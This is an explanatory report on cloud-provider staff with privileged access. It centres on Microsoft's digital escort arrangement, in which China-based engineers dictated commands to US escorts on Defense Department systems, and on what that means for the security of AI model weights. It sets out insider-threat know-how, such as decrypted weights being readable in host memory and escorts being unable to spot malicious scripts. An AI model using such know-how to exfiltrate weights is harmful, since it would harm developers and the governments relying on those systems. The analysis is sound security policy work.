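# Cloud provider staff with privileged access: the Microsoft digital escort case and the security of AI model weights

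## Who at a cloud provider can reach a customer's systems?

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A customer, such as a company or government agency, runs its programs and keeps its data on machines owned by a provider, often Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose staff keep the machines working. Some of these staff have privileged access, meaning they can administer, repair or change a system in ways that an ordinary user cannot. "Provider staff" includes all of the provider's employees, contractors and subcontractors, but not the customer's own people.

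In July 2025, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain US Defense Department cloud systems by directing "digital escorts", screened US-based workers who entered the commands for them. AI companies that rent computers from a cloud provider face a similar problem, because their model files are stored on the provider's machines.

### What the customer rents and what the provider keeps

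Each server in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, runs a program called the hypervisor directly on its hardware. The hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines so that several customers can share it without seeing each other's work. According to Microsoft, one virtual machine runs the provider's own operating system, and the others, called "guests", belong to customers. Firmware, the low-level software in chips and circuit boards that starts the machine, sits below the hypervisor. The control plane is the set of management systems through which people create, copy, reconfigure and delete virtual machines across all the servers.

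How much of a cloud system the customer controls depends on what it rents. The *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Defense Department's IT agency, uses the usual definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. A customer that rents infrastructure chooses its own operating systems and applications. A customer that rents a platform controls only the applications it puts there. With rented software, such as email in a web browser, it may control no more than a few settings. In all three cases, provider staff manage the underlying infrastructure, which includes the buildings, the hardware, the firmware, the hypervisor and the provider's side of the control plane.

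### The people and their reach

The engineers who maintain the service have the most extensive reach into customers' systems. They write and update the hypervisor, the storage systems and the control plane, and they investigate failures. Under Microsoft's rules, none of them has standing access to customer data. An engineer who needs it gets temporary credentials for one incident, after approval (just-in-time access), and the company says that operating Azure does not require customer data. The engineers' job does require changing software, and Microsoft has different people request, approve and deploy each change. This makes it harder for one engineer to push through a malicious change, but a bad change that gets past them can affect many customers at once. Maintenance engineers work remotely, so they have little chance to steal equipment, but they may be far from the customer. Microsoft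 (2022) told customers with export-controlled data that, in the ordinary commercial cloud, some operations staff with access to that data may be in other countries or be nationals of them.

Support staff can answer most customers' requests for help without access to data. For example, a support worker anywhere in the world can explain a setting without touching the customer's systems. Faults in the customer's own virtual machine are harder to deal with. A virtual machine that crashes can leave behind a file holding a copy of its memory, and Microsoft acknowledges that this file may contain customer data. Its engineers cannot open the file without the customer's approval. With that approval, a support worker can read whatever was in memory at the moment of the crash, which could include passwords or keys. Support staff do not handle hardware, and maintenance engineers normally make any changes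 to the platform itself.

Data-center technicians have a great deal of physical access to machines but very little login access. They replace failed parts and move servers, so they could steal a drive. Microsoft encrypts everything on its storage devices with keys that technicians do not hold, so a thief would need to get a key from somewhere else to read the data. The company also allows only authorized personnel to transport equipment and, according to its asset rules, wipes or destroys storage media before disposal. Its login rules vary by service. For Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft prohibits any login to the infrastructure from inside a data center. More generally, technicians who need a login get one limited to the operations they perform. Drive encryption does not protect data that is already unlocked in the memory of a running machine.

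Hardware makers send their own repair staff when a failure is beyond the technicians. A dishonest visitor could try to swap a component or alter firmware. Microsoft says that at its sites an escort accompanies the visitor and reviews their work, a control room watches on camera, and the visitor's badge expires within 24 hours. The escort may be a data-center engineer whose job also includes patrols and letting in the cleaners; Microsoft classes that role as having no access to customer data. NIST's guidance for on-site maintenance of government systems, which ProPublica quotes, is stricter, requiring that people without clearances or US citizenship have an escort who is fully cleared and "technically qualified". As a further safeguard, Microsoft builds servers with a chip-level check on the integrity of their components, and Google can tie each server's identity to its hardware and to the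 software it starts with. A hardware maker that supplies firmware updates can also reach a machine without a visit.

Contractors from staffing companies have the access that comes with the job they fill, and Microsoft applies the same access restrictions to them as to its own engineers. Some of these jobs are sensitive: ProPublica identified at least two firms, Insight Global and ASM Research, that supplied digital escorts, who typed commands into government systems. The staffing company hires, trains and pays the contractor, and the customer may never have heard of it.

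Executives seldom need a login to customers' systems. One who wanted a customer's data would have to go through the approval process like anyone else, or tell a subordinate to get it. Their power comes from deciding what the approval process is, which country a maintenance team works from and how much to spend on supervising it. DISA recognized this in 2017 for classified systems. It required a provider to have people with security clearances managing the service, including top corporate management, or to show that it could meet that requirement.

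### Access to data and access to the machine

Cloud providers' assurances mostly cover who has permission to open a customer's files, for how long and with whose approval. Someone without that permission can still administer the machine on which the files are open. A computer has to decrypt data to work on it, so anyone with enough skill who controls the system's underlying layers can read the data while it is in use.

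In an ordinary deployment, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, the security documentation of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere sells protection against such access, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the Defense Department took much the same view. DISA wrote in 2017 that provider staff typically have no approval to see customer data, but it considered them able to gain access to it through their duties.

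Operators can also reach a customer's system through the control plane, without reading its memory. Even when they cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine, they can usually shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The duplicate is stored somewhere the customer did not choose, and whether the operator can read it depends on who holds the encryption keys.

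None of this means that provider staff routinely look at customer data. But an employee whose permissions give them "no access to customer data" may still be able to reach it in the worst case.

### Where a model's weights are

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which describes how to combine them, they make up the model. Training is expensive. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cites a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone who steals a copy of the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and restrictions don't apply to the stolen copy.

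According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. That is a lot of data to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a single pocket-sized drive.

A stored model's weights are files on the provider's disks. If the developer has encrypted them, a technician who takes a disk or a storage engineer who copies a file can't read the weights without the key. The weights are then about as safe as the system that controls access to the key, so it matters a good deal whether the developer or the provider runs that system.

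To load a model, the server usually fetches the encrypted weight files, decrypts them and passes the weights from its main processor to the AI chips that run it. Without special protection, the decrypted weights pass through the server's ordinary memory, where whoever controls the hypervisor or the host's operating system can read them.

Once the model is running, its weights sit in the memory of the AI chips, often spread over many of them. They have to be readable there because the chips multiply the actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for work on this scale. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that protecting the main processor is not enough, since the weights are in the chips' memory too. A commercial model is normally running, and it stays loaded for as long as customers are sending it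 requests, which may be weeks.

The industry's answer is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and is meant to hide it from the machine's operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people it is supposed to shut out, and the list closely matches a provider's staff. It includes support staff and anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data center. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, so the protection only partly covers technicians and visiting repairers.

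### Direct and indirect access

A person with direct access logs in and types commands. Indirect access means telling someone who has the login what to type, and the machine runs the same commands either way.

Indirect access adds a second person who can ask what a command does and refuse to enter it. How much protection this provides depends on whether that person understands the answer. It also depends on what the engineer gets to see, because an engineer diagnosing a fault needs to know a good deal about the system. People involved in Microsoft's arrangement told ProPublica that foreign engineers learned granular details of the federal cloud despite the escorts. An engineer can learn how a system is built, or damage it, without opening a customer's file.

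Microsoft's public defense relied on the distinction between direct and indirect access. The company told ProPublica that its global workers "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". The statement does not address indirect access, which is how those workers did their work.

Software updates also give engineers a looser form of access. Microsoft says that Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies and their contractors, uses the same underlying technologies as the worldwide Azure. An engineer who works on the shared code can therefore affect the government's machines without a session or an escort, provided that the change passes review and someone deploys it. Banning foreign engineers from logging in doesn't prevent them from making such changes.

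### FedRAMP, DISA and the citizenship rule

The US government has set conditions on provider staff for as long as it has bought cloud services in bulk. In 2011 it started the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a commercial cloud service once so that many federal agencies can rely on the result. An accredited third-party assessor, paid by the provider, checks the service against a standard list of security requirements, including background screening for staff.

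The Defense Department builds on that work and adds its own requirements. DISA reviews the evidence and grants a provisional authorization, which it can revoke and which covers one service, not the whole provider. The requirements vary with the sensitivity of the data, which is graded by Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the version in force in early 2025, set these minimums for provider staff. The tiers are grades of federal background investigation, from 1 (the lightest) to 5.

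| Impact Level | Data | Who may have access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data | Anyone | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including some that directly supports military operations | US citizens, US nationals and "US persons" | Tier 2 |
| 5 | Controlled information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | US citizens, US nationals and "US persons" | Tier 2 without access to customer data, generally Tier 4 with it |
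| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 for posts with government-wide impact |

The Microsoft case concerns Levels 4 and 5. "Controlled unclassified information" is information that is not secret but that law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard. At both levels, DISA expects a leak to do serious harm. A US national is, roughly, a person born in American Samoa, who owes allegiance to the United States without being a citizen. "US person" is a term from the arms-export regulations that includes permanent residents. Everyone else is a foreign person, and DISA's rule was that "No Foreign persons may have such access."

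The citizenship rule covered access to the systems that process or store the data as well as to the data itself, so a provider could not satisfy it by showing that a foreign engineer had no permission to open files. DISA's background check rules were more flexible. Level 5 staff without access to customer data needed only the lighter investigation. An administrator with a Tier 2 investigation could also work on customer data with just-in-time access under a supervisor who had passed Tier 4, but DISA did not let supervision substitute for citizenship in the same way.

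The test also depended on a person's legal status, not on where they worked. A Chinese citizen with a US green card passed, while a Chinese citizen in Shanghai without one and a British citizen in Seattle on a work visa both failed. The 2017 guide already had the same wording, so the rule was in place for most of the years in which Microsoft used digital escorts. DISA has since rewritten the personnel requirements, and by August 2026 the guide had reached Version 1, Release 7, according to the consultancy InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026).

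Microsoft's arrangement could comply with the rule only if "access" is read narrowly, so that only the person whose credentials open the session has it. On that reading, an engineer abroad who dictates commands to that person has no access. A broader reading would include the engineer, who decides which commands a Defense Department system will run.

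## How did Microsoft's digital escort arrangement work?

Most of what the public knows about digital escorts comes from ProPublica. Its reporter Renee Dudley said in a July 2026 ProPublica podcast that a Microsoft source mentioned the practice while they were discussing another story, and that she thought it too far-fetched to be true. She then found Tom Schiller, a former contractor at Insight Global, who had described the same practice on LinkedIn. Schiller also believed that Microsoft was working with the Chinese government. Dudley found no proof of that, so she needed better evidence. She found a job advertisement for a digital escort, a working escort who would talk anonymously, and Microsoft patents whose inventors she could contact.

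Microsoft and DISA confirmed that escorts existed. Several former Microsoft employees, some on the record, described how the arrangement began. The evidence about the escorts' daily work is weaker because much of it comes from one anonymous escort.

### How it began

In the years before 2016, Microsoft wanted the federal government's cloud business, but its engineers worked around the world, and it had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Microsoft assigned Indy Crowley, a senior program manager known to colleagues as the "FedRAMP whisperer", to reassure officials.

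Crowley told ProPublica that he went directly to FedRAMP's leaders and argued that the global workforce added very little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on the code in a product from another government supplier, such as IBM. The official couldn't say for certain, and Crowley argued that the government should treat the cloud the same way. He had a point, since foreign-written code runs on government computers either way. But customers can test a traditional vendor's finished product before installing it, while cloud engineers also repair running systems that hold customers' data.

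The Defense Department made the most demands. Its officials asked Crowley who at Microsoft would be "behind the curtain" and raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Crowley, who called escorts "the path of least resistance", said Microsoft would not consider this because the extra labor costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government. ProPublica's account includes no cost estimate, and Microsoft did not answer questions about it, so it is hard to tell whether hiring citizens was unaffordable or just less profitable.

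Speed was another reason for using escorts. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the concept from the start, told ProPublica that escorts let the company "go to market faster". Tom Keane, who then ran the Azure cloud platform, embraced the idea because it would help the company scale up, according to a former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy. That employee, who left before Microsoft put the idea into practice, opposed it as too risky and says Keane and Crowley dismissed the concerns. Crowley does not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica.

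Escorting was already established for on-site repairs. The government's stated purpose was to keep people without clearances or US citizenship from seeing sensitive information. An escort in an office can do much of this by keeping the visitor away from other people's desks and screens. But an engineer repairing a cloud system needs information about it, and usually understands that information better than the escort does.

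In June 2016, Microsoft announced that it had FedRAMP authorization to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. Around the same time, it began using escorts and enlisted contacts from the defense contractor Lockheed Martin to hire them. A project manager on that contract told ProPublica they had warned Microsoft that the new hires might not have the "right eyes" for the job, given the low pay Microsoft had set. Microsoft went ahead, and as its government business grew, it turned to more subcontractors, most of them staffing companies.

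### The design in Microsoft's patents

Microsoft described an escort model in a patent application it filed on November 5, 2015. The patent, *Incident management to maintain control of restricted data in cloud computing environments*, was issued in 2020, and its inventors include Keane and Nair.

The patent addresses the problem that Crowley had been discussing with officials. A cloud that holds restricted data has a group of screened staff with standing access to that data. Microsoft wrote that these staff may be too few, or may lack the expertise, to deal with every fault. Engineers who have the expertise may live in another country and may not have gone through the same screening. The patent sets out four ways to use these engineers' knowledge and ranks them by how well they protect data.

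| Method | How the repair happens | What the unscreened engineer can see | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated operations | Software recognizes a known fault and runs a fix that screened staff approved in advance | Nothing, as the engineer takes no part | Highest |
| Remote operations | The engineer selects an operation in a web portal, and a screened worker must approve any that could expose restricted data | Results, after the screened worker has removed restricted data | Highest |
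| Just-in-time access | The engineer gets limited access for a limited time | Whatever that access allows | Lower |
| Escort session | The engineer works in a session that a screened worker has opened and is watching | Whatever the screened worker's access allows | "Likely" the lowest |

Microsoft's own designers therefore considered escorting the weakest of the four, before the company put it into practice. Their reason was that the engineer in an escort session has the same level of access as the escort, so if restricted data appears on the screen, the engineer may see it at least briefly before the escort can react.

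In the patent's version, the escort connects to the system with their own credentials, and both people can then control the mouse and keyboard. The engineer does the troubleshooting while the escort watches and can end the session at any time. ProPublica's sources described a different practice, in which the engineer sent commands and the escort entered them. The patent's version also conflicts with DISA's statement that experts under escort had no "direct, hands-on access", since an engineer who controls the keyboard has that access.

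The patent shows that people at Microsoft, including the head of its cloud platform, had considered access by unscreened engineers abroad and knew of safer methods than escorting. It does not prove that Microsoft ever used shared control, since companies patent many designs they don't build. The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, cover only just-in-time access.

A related patent, *Maintaining control over restricted data during deployment to cloud computing environments* (Bartholomew, Kippen and colleagues, 2018), covers software updates written by engineers who have no authority to install them. The 2015 application describes a process in which the engineer writes the update and a description of what it does, a second engineer approves it, and a screened worker then reads the description and decides whether to let the update in. If the worker approves, the system installs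 the update automatically. The screened worker therefore relies on a description written by the engineer whose work they are supposed to check.

Microsoft also patented ways to decide automatically on engineers' requests for temporary access. *Just-in-time access based on screening criteria to maintain control of restricted data* (Prasad, 2020) describes a service that bases the decision on the engineer's screening. *Just-in-time access based on geolocation to maintain control of restricted data* (2021) describes a similar service that uses location.

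### One maintenance ticket

Suppose that a firewall, the software that decides which network traffic may enter a system, needs an update in the Defense Department's part of the Microsoft cloud. According to ProPublica, the work went as follows:

1. A Microsoft engineer in China files an online "ticket" to take on the job.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, the company's video and chat program.
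4. The engineer briefly explains the job, then sends the escort the commands that will carry it out.
5. The escort, after little or no inspection, copies the commands and pastes them into the federal cloud, which runs them with the escort's permissions.

Other jobs included installing an update to fix a bug and reviewing logs (a system's records of its own activity) to find the cause of a fault.

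Microsoft told ProPublica that an employee in the United States also reviews requests through an internal process called Lockbox, but it would not give details.

Each repair involved an engineer, who had the technical knowledge and chose the commands, and an escort, who had the security clearance and the login. The two did not check each other's work as two engineers would.

### What the escort could notice

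Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that escorts "would have no idea" if an engineer ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious.

A script is a file of commands that a computer carries out in order. Its author can give it any name. Someone who runs "fix_servers.sh" sees that name and any messages the author chose to display, and the author could have it display "repair successful" whatever else it did. To check the script, the escort would have to open the file, read each command, look into any other programs it starts, and know what a normal repair of that service looks like. The anonymous escort gave a similar example, of an engineer who installs an update that lets an outsider into the network. An update can be even harder to check, because software often comes in a form that people can't easily read.

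The escorts had a better chance of catching an engineer viewing data they should not see, because recognizing a list of names and addresses takes much less expertise than reading code. Erickson said the escorts were "somewhat technically proficient" and were mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal information, by accident or on purpose. An escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file an incident report. Erickson acknowledged that an escort does not prevent engineers from doing harm and only ensures that there is "a recording and a witness". He also thought that an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems.

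Nair was more confident. He said the remaining risk was "minimal" because escorts completed training for their role before accessing a live system, and audit logs and other safeguards could alert Microsoft or the government to problems. In August 2025, Microsoft similarly told ProPublica that escorted sessions were "tightly monitored" and had further layers of protection.

An audit log, however, records a command that has already run. It helps investigators find out what happened, and it can limit the damage if someone reads it soon enough. The anonymous escort agreed that a malicious update would "absolutely" get caught but had no idea whether that would happen before the update did damage. Microsoft also mentioned automated code reviews. These can stop a bad software change before release, but not a command pasted into a live session unless that command goes through the same review.

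DISA defended the arrangement in terms close to Microsoft's. It told ProPublica that escorts were used in "select unclassified environments" for difficult faults, and that the experts only offered "guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators", who did the work. But an escort who can't evaluate the engineer's commands has the authority to accept or reject them without the knowledge to do so. David Mihelcic, DISA's former chief technology officer, said that the department should not trust the engineer and that the escort is "not really capable".

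The escorts' lack of knowledge was hard to fix. Erickson explained it by saying that when an underlying cloud service fails, only the Microsoft staff who work on it know how to repair it. An escort who could reliably check their commands would need much of the same knowledge, and Microsoft could then have given that person the repair job.

### The escorts and their employers

Insight Global advertised for an escort in January 2025. The job paid $18 to $28 an hour, or about $37,000 a year for full-time work at the lowest rate. The main requirement was a valid "secret" clearance from the Defense Department. Specific technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The escort was to bring engineers without clearances into the secure environment and prevent leaks of confidential information.

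The other figures come from the anonymous escort, who worked for Insight Global. This person said the company had about 50 escorts, who together handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. The escort also mentioned dozens of tickets a week from China, which is consistent with the monthly figure. If these figures are right, each escort dealt with China-based staff between a few times and 20 times a month on average, in addition to any work with engineers in other countries.

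One advertisement and one employee are limited evidence about a program that ran for nearly a decade. The advertised pay may not be typical of earlier years or of other firms. The interaction count covers only Insight Global, not the escorts at ASM Research, a subsidiary of the consulting company Accenture. Dudley and her colleague Doris Burke searched LinkedIn for Insight Global employees and for profiles that mentioned digital escorting, and compiled a list of more than 100 people, most of whom had recently left the military. That list isn't a full count of escorts either, because it leaves out anyone without a profile and may include people who did other work at Insight Global.

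Former soldiers suited the job because they often already had a clearance, which spared the new employer much of the vetting. "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers," the escort told ProPublica.

Insight Global disputed this. It said that it evaluates candidates' technical abilities in interviews, that it trains new employees, and that a clearance is only "one piece of the puzzle". It also said that escorts get training in cybersecurity and insider threats as part of the clearance process. Microsoft said that its contracts with these firms list the technical tasks escorts must be able to perform, and that the escorts' training covers protecting sensitive data and the specific commands in use.

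The escort replied that the training did not come close to closing the gap, because the jobs varied so much that nobody could learn enough about all of them. Both accounts may be accurate, since a worker can know how to open a session, follow a procedure and spot a password on a screen without knowing whether an unfamiliar command is safe.

The escort had also raised the problem repeatedly with Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025, and with Insight Global's lawyers. Microsoft thanked the escort, and Insight Global said it would consider the concerns. Neither company answered ProPublica's questions about this account, but Microsoft said it meets regularly with its contractors to discuss questions and concerns, and that it assumes anyone with access to its live systems can pose a risk, wherever they work.

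US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the program was designed to comply with contracting rules but exposed the department to unacceptable risk (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Warns Microsoft*). The companies had not distinguished compliance from risk, and had mostly answered questions about risk by pointing to training, clearances and rules.

### What Microsoft told its customers

Customers who read Microsoft's public material would have had a different impression of who maintained Azure Government. Microsoft's *Raising the Bar* (2016), published on July 1, about when escorting began, described the company's screening of "all our operators" there. The screening included verification of US citizenship, a background check every two years, and a federal fingerprint check against FBI databases every five years.

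Three years later, *History of Microsoft Cloud Service Offerings leading to the US Sovereign Cloud* (Wakeman, 2019) told customers that Azure Government's support staff were "restricted to screened US Persons". Microsoft made the same promise about its version of Office 365 for the Defense Department. Neither post mentions engineers abroad working through escorts.

Microsoft could defend this wording by counting only the person with the login, the same narrow reading that the arrangement needed to satisfy the citizenship rule. But a customer would naturally expect a promise about support staff to cover the person who finds the fault and writes the fix.

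Microsoft acknowledged in an online reply to customers that foreign nationals might help support its government clouds when the work required no access to the environment. Its example was a printing problem in Microsoft Word. An expert can explain how to fix that without learning anything about the customer's systems. Escorts were used when someone had to enter the environment.

### Other federal departments

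A week after its first report, ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used engineers in China to maintain the Government Community Cloud (GCC), a service for federal, state and local agencies. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement there. The numbers of escorts and tickets in GCC have not been published.

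FedRAMP approved GCC for "moderate" impact information, where a breach could seriously harm an agency's operations or individuals. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, for example, used GCC to support criminal and civil investigations and lawsuits. The division's files could be valuable to a company under investigation as well as to a foreign government.

The Defense Department's citizenship rule did not apply to the civilian agencies that used GCC, although Wakeman notes that some regulations they work under, such as those for criminal justice records and tax information, do require screened US staff. GCC was also less separate from Microsoft's ordinary business than the Defense Department's cloud was. Azure Government is an isolated system, but Wakeman described GCC as an enclave within the worldwide commercial cloud. Screened US staff supported GCC's core services, such as email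 and file storage, but dozens of other services had no such restriction, including Azure Active Directory, which checks users' identities when they log in.

An attentive customer could therefore have learned in 2019 that people outside the United States might support parts of GCC. But the customer could not have learned from Wakeman's post alone that some of those people were in China, or that escorts entered commands for them. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort arrangement to FedRAMP but would not say whether the documents mentioned China.

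ProPublica asked three of Microsoft's competitors whether they did the same. Amazon said that it did not use personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said that it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Those statements do not rule out the use of engineers in other foreign countries. Google said that it had no digital escort program and that the staff who support its sensitive government systems meet the requirements for location, citizenship and clearance. If so, at least one large provider has managed to staff such systems in the way that Crowley had called a nonstarter. Google did not say what this cost or how many systems it covered.

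### The SharePoint team in China

In August 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft also relied on engineers in China in a looser way. For years, a team there had maintained SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organization. Screenshots from the company's internal work-tracking system showed team members recently fixing bugs in the "on-premises" version, which customers install and run on their own computers.

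These engineers changed the program's code, and Microsoft distributed the result for customers to install. No escort was involved because the engineers were not entering anyone's system. Crowley described a similar situation when he asked about IBM's code. The Defense Department's rule about access to cloud systems was not written for such cases.

The supervision also differed. Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised the team and that a manager had to review the team's code. An engineer reviewing a change can take time over it and ask for tests before customers receive it, whereas an escort had to act during a live session, usually without the training to read the code. Review can still miss problems, especially a subtle weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake.

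The report drew attention because Microsoft had announced the month before that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were exploiting flaws in on-premises SharePoint. The hackers reached the systems of hundreds of companies and agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. ProPublica reported that it was unclear whether the China-based team had any part in the attack.

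Microsoft said at the time that it was already moving the SharePoint work out of China. It had stopped using engineers there for the Defense Department's cloud in July. In June 2026, Feng reported in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* that the company was laying off an estimated 200 to 400 Azure employees in Beijing and Shanghai and had offered some of them a move to Canada. Employees linked the cuts to tighter data rules in Washington and Beijing. Microsoft described the transfers as an optional part of managing its global business.

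## How did the arrangement pass government review?

Microsoft has maintained that it told the government about digital escorts and that the government approved them. ProPublica obtained a copy of the security plan that Microsoft filed with DISA in February 2025, which partly supports this claim. Microsoft described escorts in the plan, and DISA accepted the plan, but Microsoft did not mention that the escorted engineers could be foreigners working abroad.

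### The chain of review

A commercial cloud service needs several approvals before it can hold the Defense Department's Impact Level 4 or 5 data. Under the requirements that DISA published in January 2025, the process went roughly as follows:

1. An organization within the department sponsors the service.
2. The provider explains how it protects the service in a System Security Plan and supporting documents.
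3. The provider's third-party assessor checks the service against FedRAMP's requirements and the department's additional ones, then writes a report.
4. DISA's assessment staff validate the report and judge the overall risk.
5. A DISA official grants the provisional authorization on behalf of the department's chief information officer.
6. The organization that will use the service decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

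Because DISA also reuses FedRAMP's documents, most reviewers work from papers that somebody else wrote. Only the provider knows first-hand who does the maintenance.

A company called Kratos assessed Microsoft for its initial FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations and then every year afterward. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. Those officials probably learned what they knew about escorts from Microsoft's documents and from what Kratos chose to report.

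DISA divided the review of staffing among several parties. Its reviewers had to check the provider's security clearance policy, and the provider had to show that it graded jobs by risk and screened people accordingly. DISA also told the department's organizations to review the investigations required for each kind of job and to cover them in their contracts. Each reviewer could therefore assume that another had asked who the engineers were.

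### The plan of February 28, 2025

The 125-page plan discusses escorts about two-thirds of the way through, in several paragraphs under the heading "Escorted Access". Microsoft distinguished between staff who had passed background screening for Azure Government and staff who had not. It wrote that when "non-screened personnel" request access, a screened operator who already has access "provides escorted access".

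A reviewer could learn from this that unscreened people worked on the government's cloud under supervision. But Microsoft left out that some of them were foreign citizens in other countries. According to ProPublica, the plan mentions neither foreign engineers nor the company's operations in China. Microsoft also left out that the escort might work for a staffing company. A reader would probably take "operator" to mean one of Microsoft's own engineers, not a contractor hired mainly for a security clearance.

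"Non-screened" is broad enough to cover both an American engineer in Seattle whose background check is still under way and a Chinese citizen in Shanghai whom Microsoft never intended to screen. DISA might reasonably have let the American work under supervision for a few weeks, but it had a flat rule against giving the engineer in Shanghai access.

A suspicious reviewer could have worked this out. Microsoft's screening for Azure Government included a citizenship check, so people who had not passed it might not be US citizens. Defense Department officials had also raised the company's global workforce with Microsoft's Indy Crowley about a decade earlier. Microsoft says its security documents had described escorts in similar terms for years, which would have given the department more than one chance to ask.

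It isn't clear whether anyone at DISA understood what they were approving. People familiar with the review told ProPublica that senior DISA officials took part, but the officials did not respond to the newsroom's messages. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not answer when asked whether they knew about the engineers in China, and said that information in such plans is proprietary. Microsoft did not comment on the omissions but defended its monitoring of escorted sessions.

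John Sherman was the department's chief information officer under President Biden, and DISA granted its authorizations on behalf of his office. He had not heard of digital escorts before the reporting. He thought Microsoft should admit it was wrong. He also called the episode a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor", and said such a question would have exposed the practice. His criticism of the review is fair, but it also shows how much the review depended on the provider volunteering information, since a reviewer can't list every arrangement a company might invent.

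### Did Microsoft break the rules?

Two sets of rules applied, and the answer differs between them.

NIST's standard for maintenance staff, which FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel* reproduces, allows people who are not US citizens to work on a government system. Those without the necessary permissions must have an escort who is cleared, authorized and technically qualified. Before their work starts, someone must also wipe the system's working memory and disconnect its storage, or use alternative controls defined by the organization. These steps suit a technician repairing one office computer, but on a running cloud service they would mean taking the service offline. FedRAMP's current Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of requirements, includes the escort but leaves out the wiping and disconnecting, so more depends on the escort's ability.

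Microsoft's escorts had clearances and their own logins, but their technical qualifications are much more doubtful. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel*, which repeats the explanatory text for this standard, ties a supervisor's technical competence to the maintenance being performed. Someone supervising a firewall change should therefore understand firewall changes. Microsoft says it trained its escorts, but if they could not recognize a malicious script, as Matthew Erickson believes, it is hard to see how they met the standard.

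Nobody in the review had a firm test of whether an escort was "technically qualified." The Defense Department sets experience, training and certification standards for cybersecurity workers, but DISA exempted commercial providers below Impact Level 6. DISA said it would be too complicated to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains its staff. Assessors checked only that the provider met a more general requirement to train security personnel, which an escort could satisfy without being able to follow the engineer's work.

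The standard was meant to keep unscreened people from seeing sensitive information and to deny them "electronic access" to it, according to the NIST text on myctrl.tools, a reference site. An escort who could stop an engineer from reading data on the screen, but not from running a script that copied it elsewhere, met only part of that purpose.

DISA's citizenship rule was stricter than NIST's standard, and here Microsoft's position is weaker. In its personnel requirements, DISA mentioned escorts as an alternative to screening only for people such as janitors, who enter the server rooms but have no electronic access. It offered no such alternative to people who work on the system itself. (The consultancy InfusionPoints reads the June 2026 version of the guide in the same way.)

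Microsoft wrote in its own plan that unscreened staff request "access" and receive "escorted access". This wording weakens its best argument, which was that an engineer who only dictates commands has no access.

DISA's conduct is the main point in Microsoft's favor. The agency wrote the rule, accepted the plan, and defended escorts when ProPublica first asked about them. Even in August 2025, the Office of the Secretary of Defense told ProPublica that using foreign engineers with escorts for "infrastructure support" "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on the engineers' country of origin. It added that the engineers could view systems but not operate them. Until the department tightened its position the next month, a provider had some grounds for saying that the government did not read its own rule as a complete ban.

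But approval is a good defense only if the people who gave it knew the relevant facts, and there is no public evidence that DISA did. The arrangement probably broke the citizenship rule as worded in the January 2025 guide. Whether it met NIST's standard is less clear, because Microsoft met the parts about clearance and authorization but probably fell short on technical qualification in at least some sessions.

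### Warnings that led nowhere

Several people had warned Microsoft about escorts from the inside, without success. In 2024, a warning also reached DISA.

Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor whose LinkedIn posts later helped ProPublica find the story, learned about escorting while working briefly for the company as a software developer. He contacted a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several members of Congress about it. By July 2024 his complaint had reached DISA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, whose office interviewed him under oath. Schiller told ProPublica that the office also interviewed three other people connected to Insight Global.

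The inspector general closed the case in August. The office wrote to Schiller that the matter was "best addressed by the appropriate DISA management" and that it had passed his information on to them. This sent the complaint back to the agency that had authorized Microsoft's service, whose judgment Schiller was questioning. There is still a case for the decision, since inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse, and whether an approved practice is safe enough can look like a question for the managers responsible.

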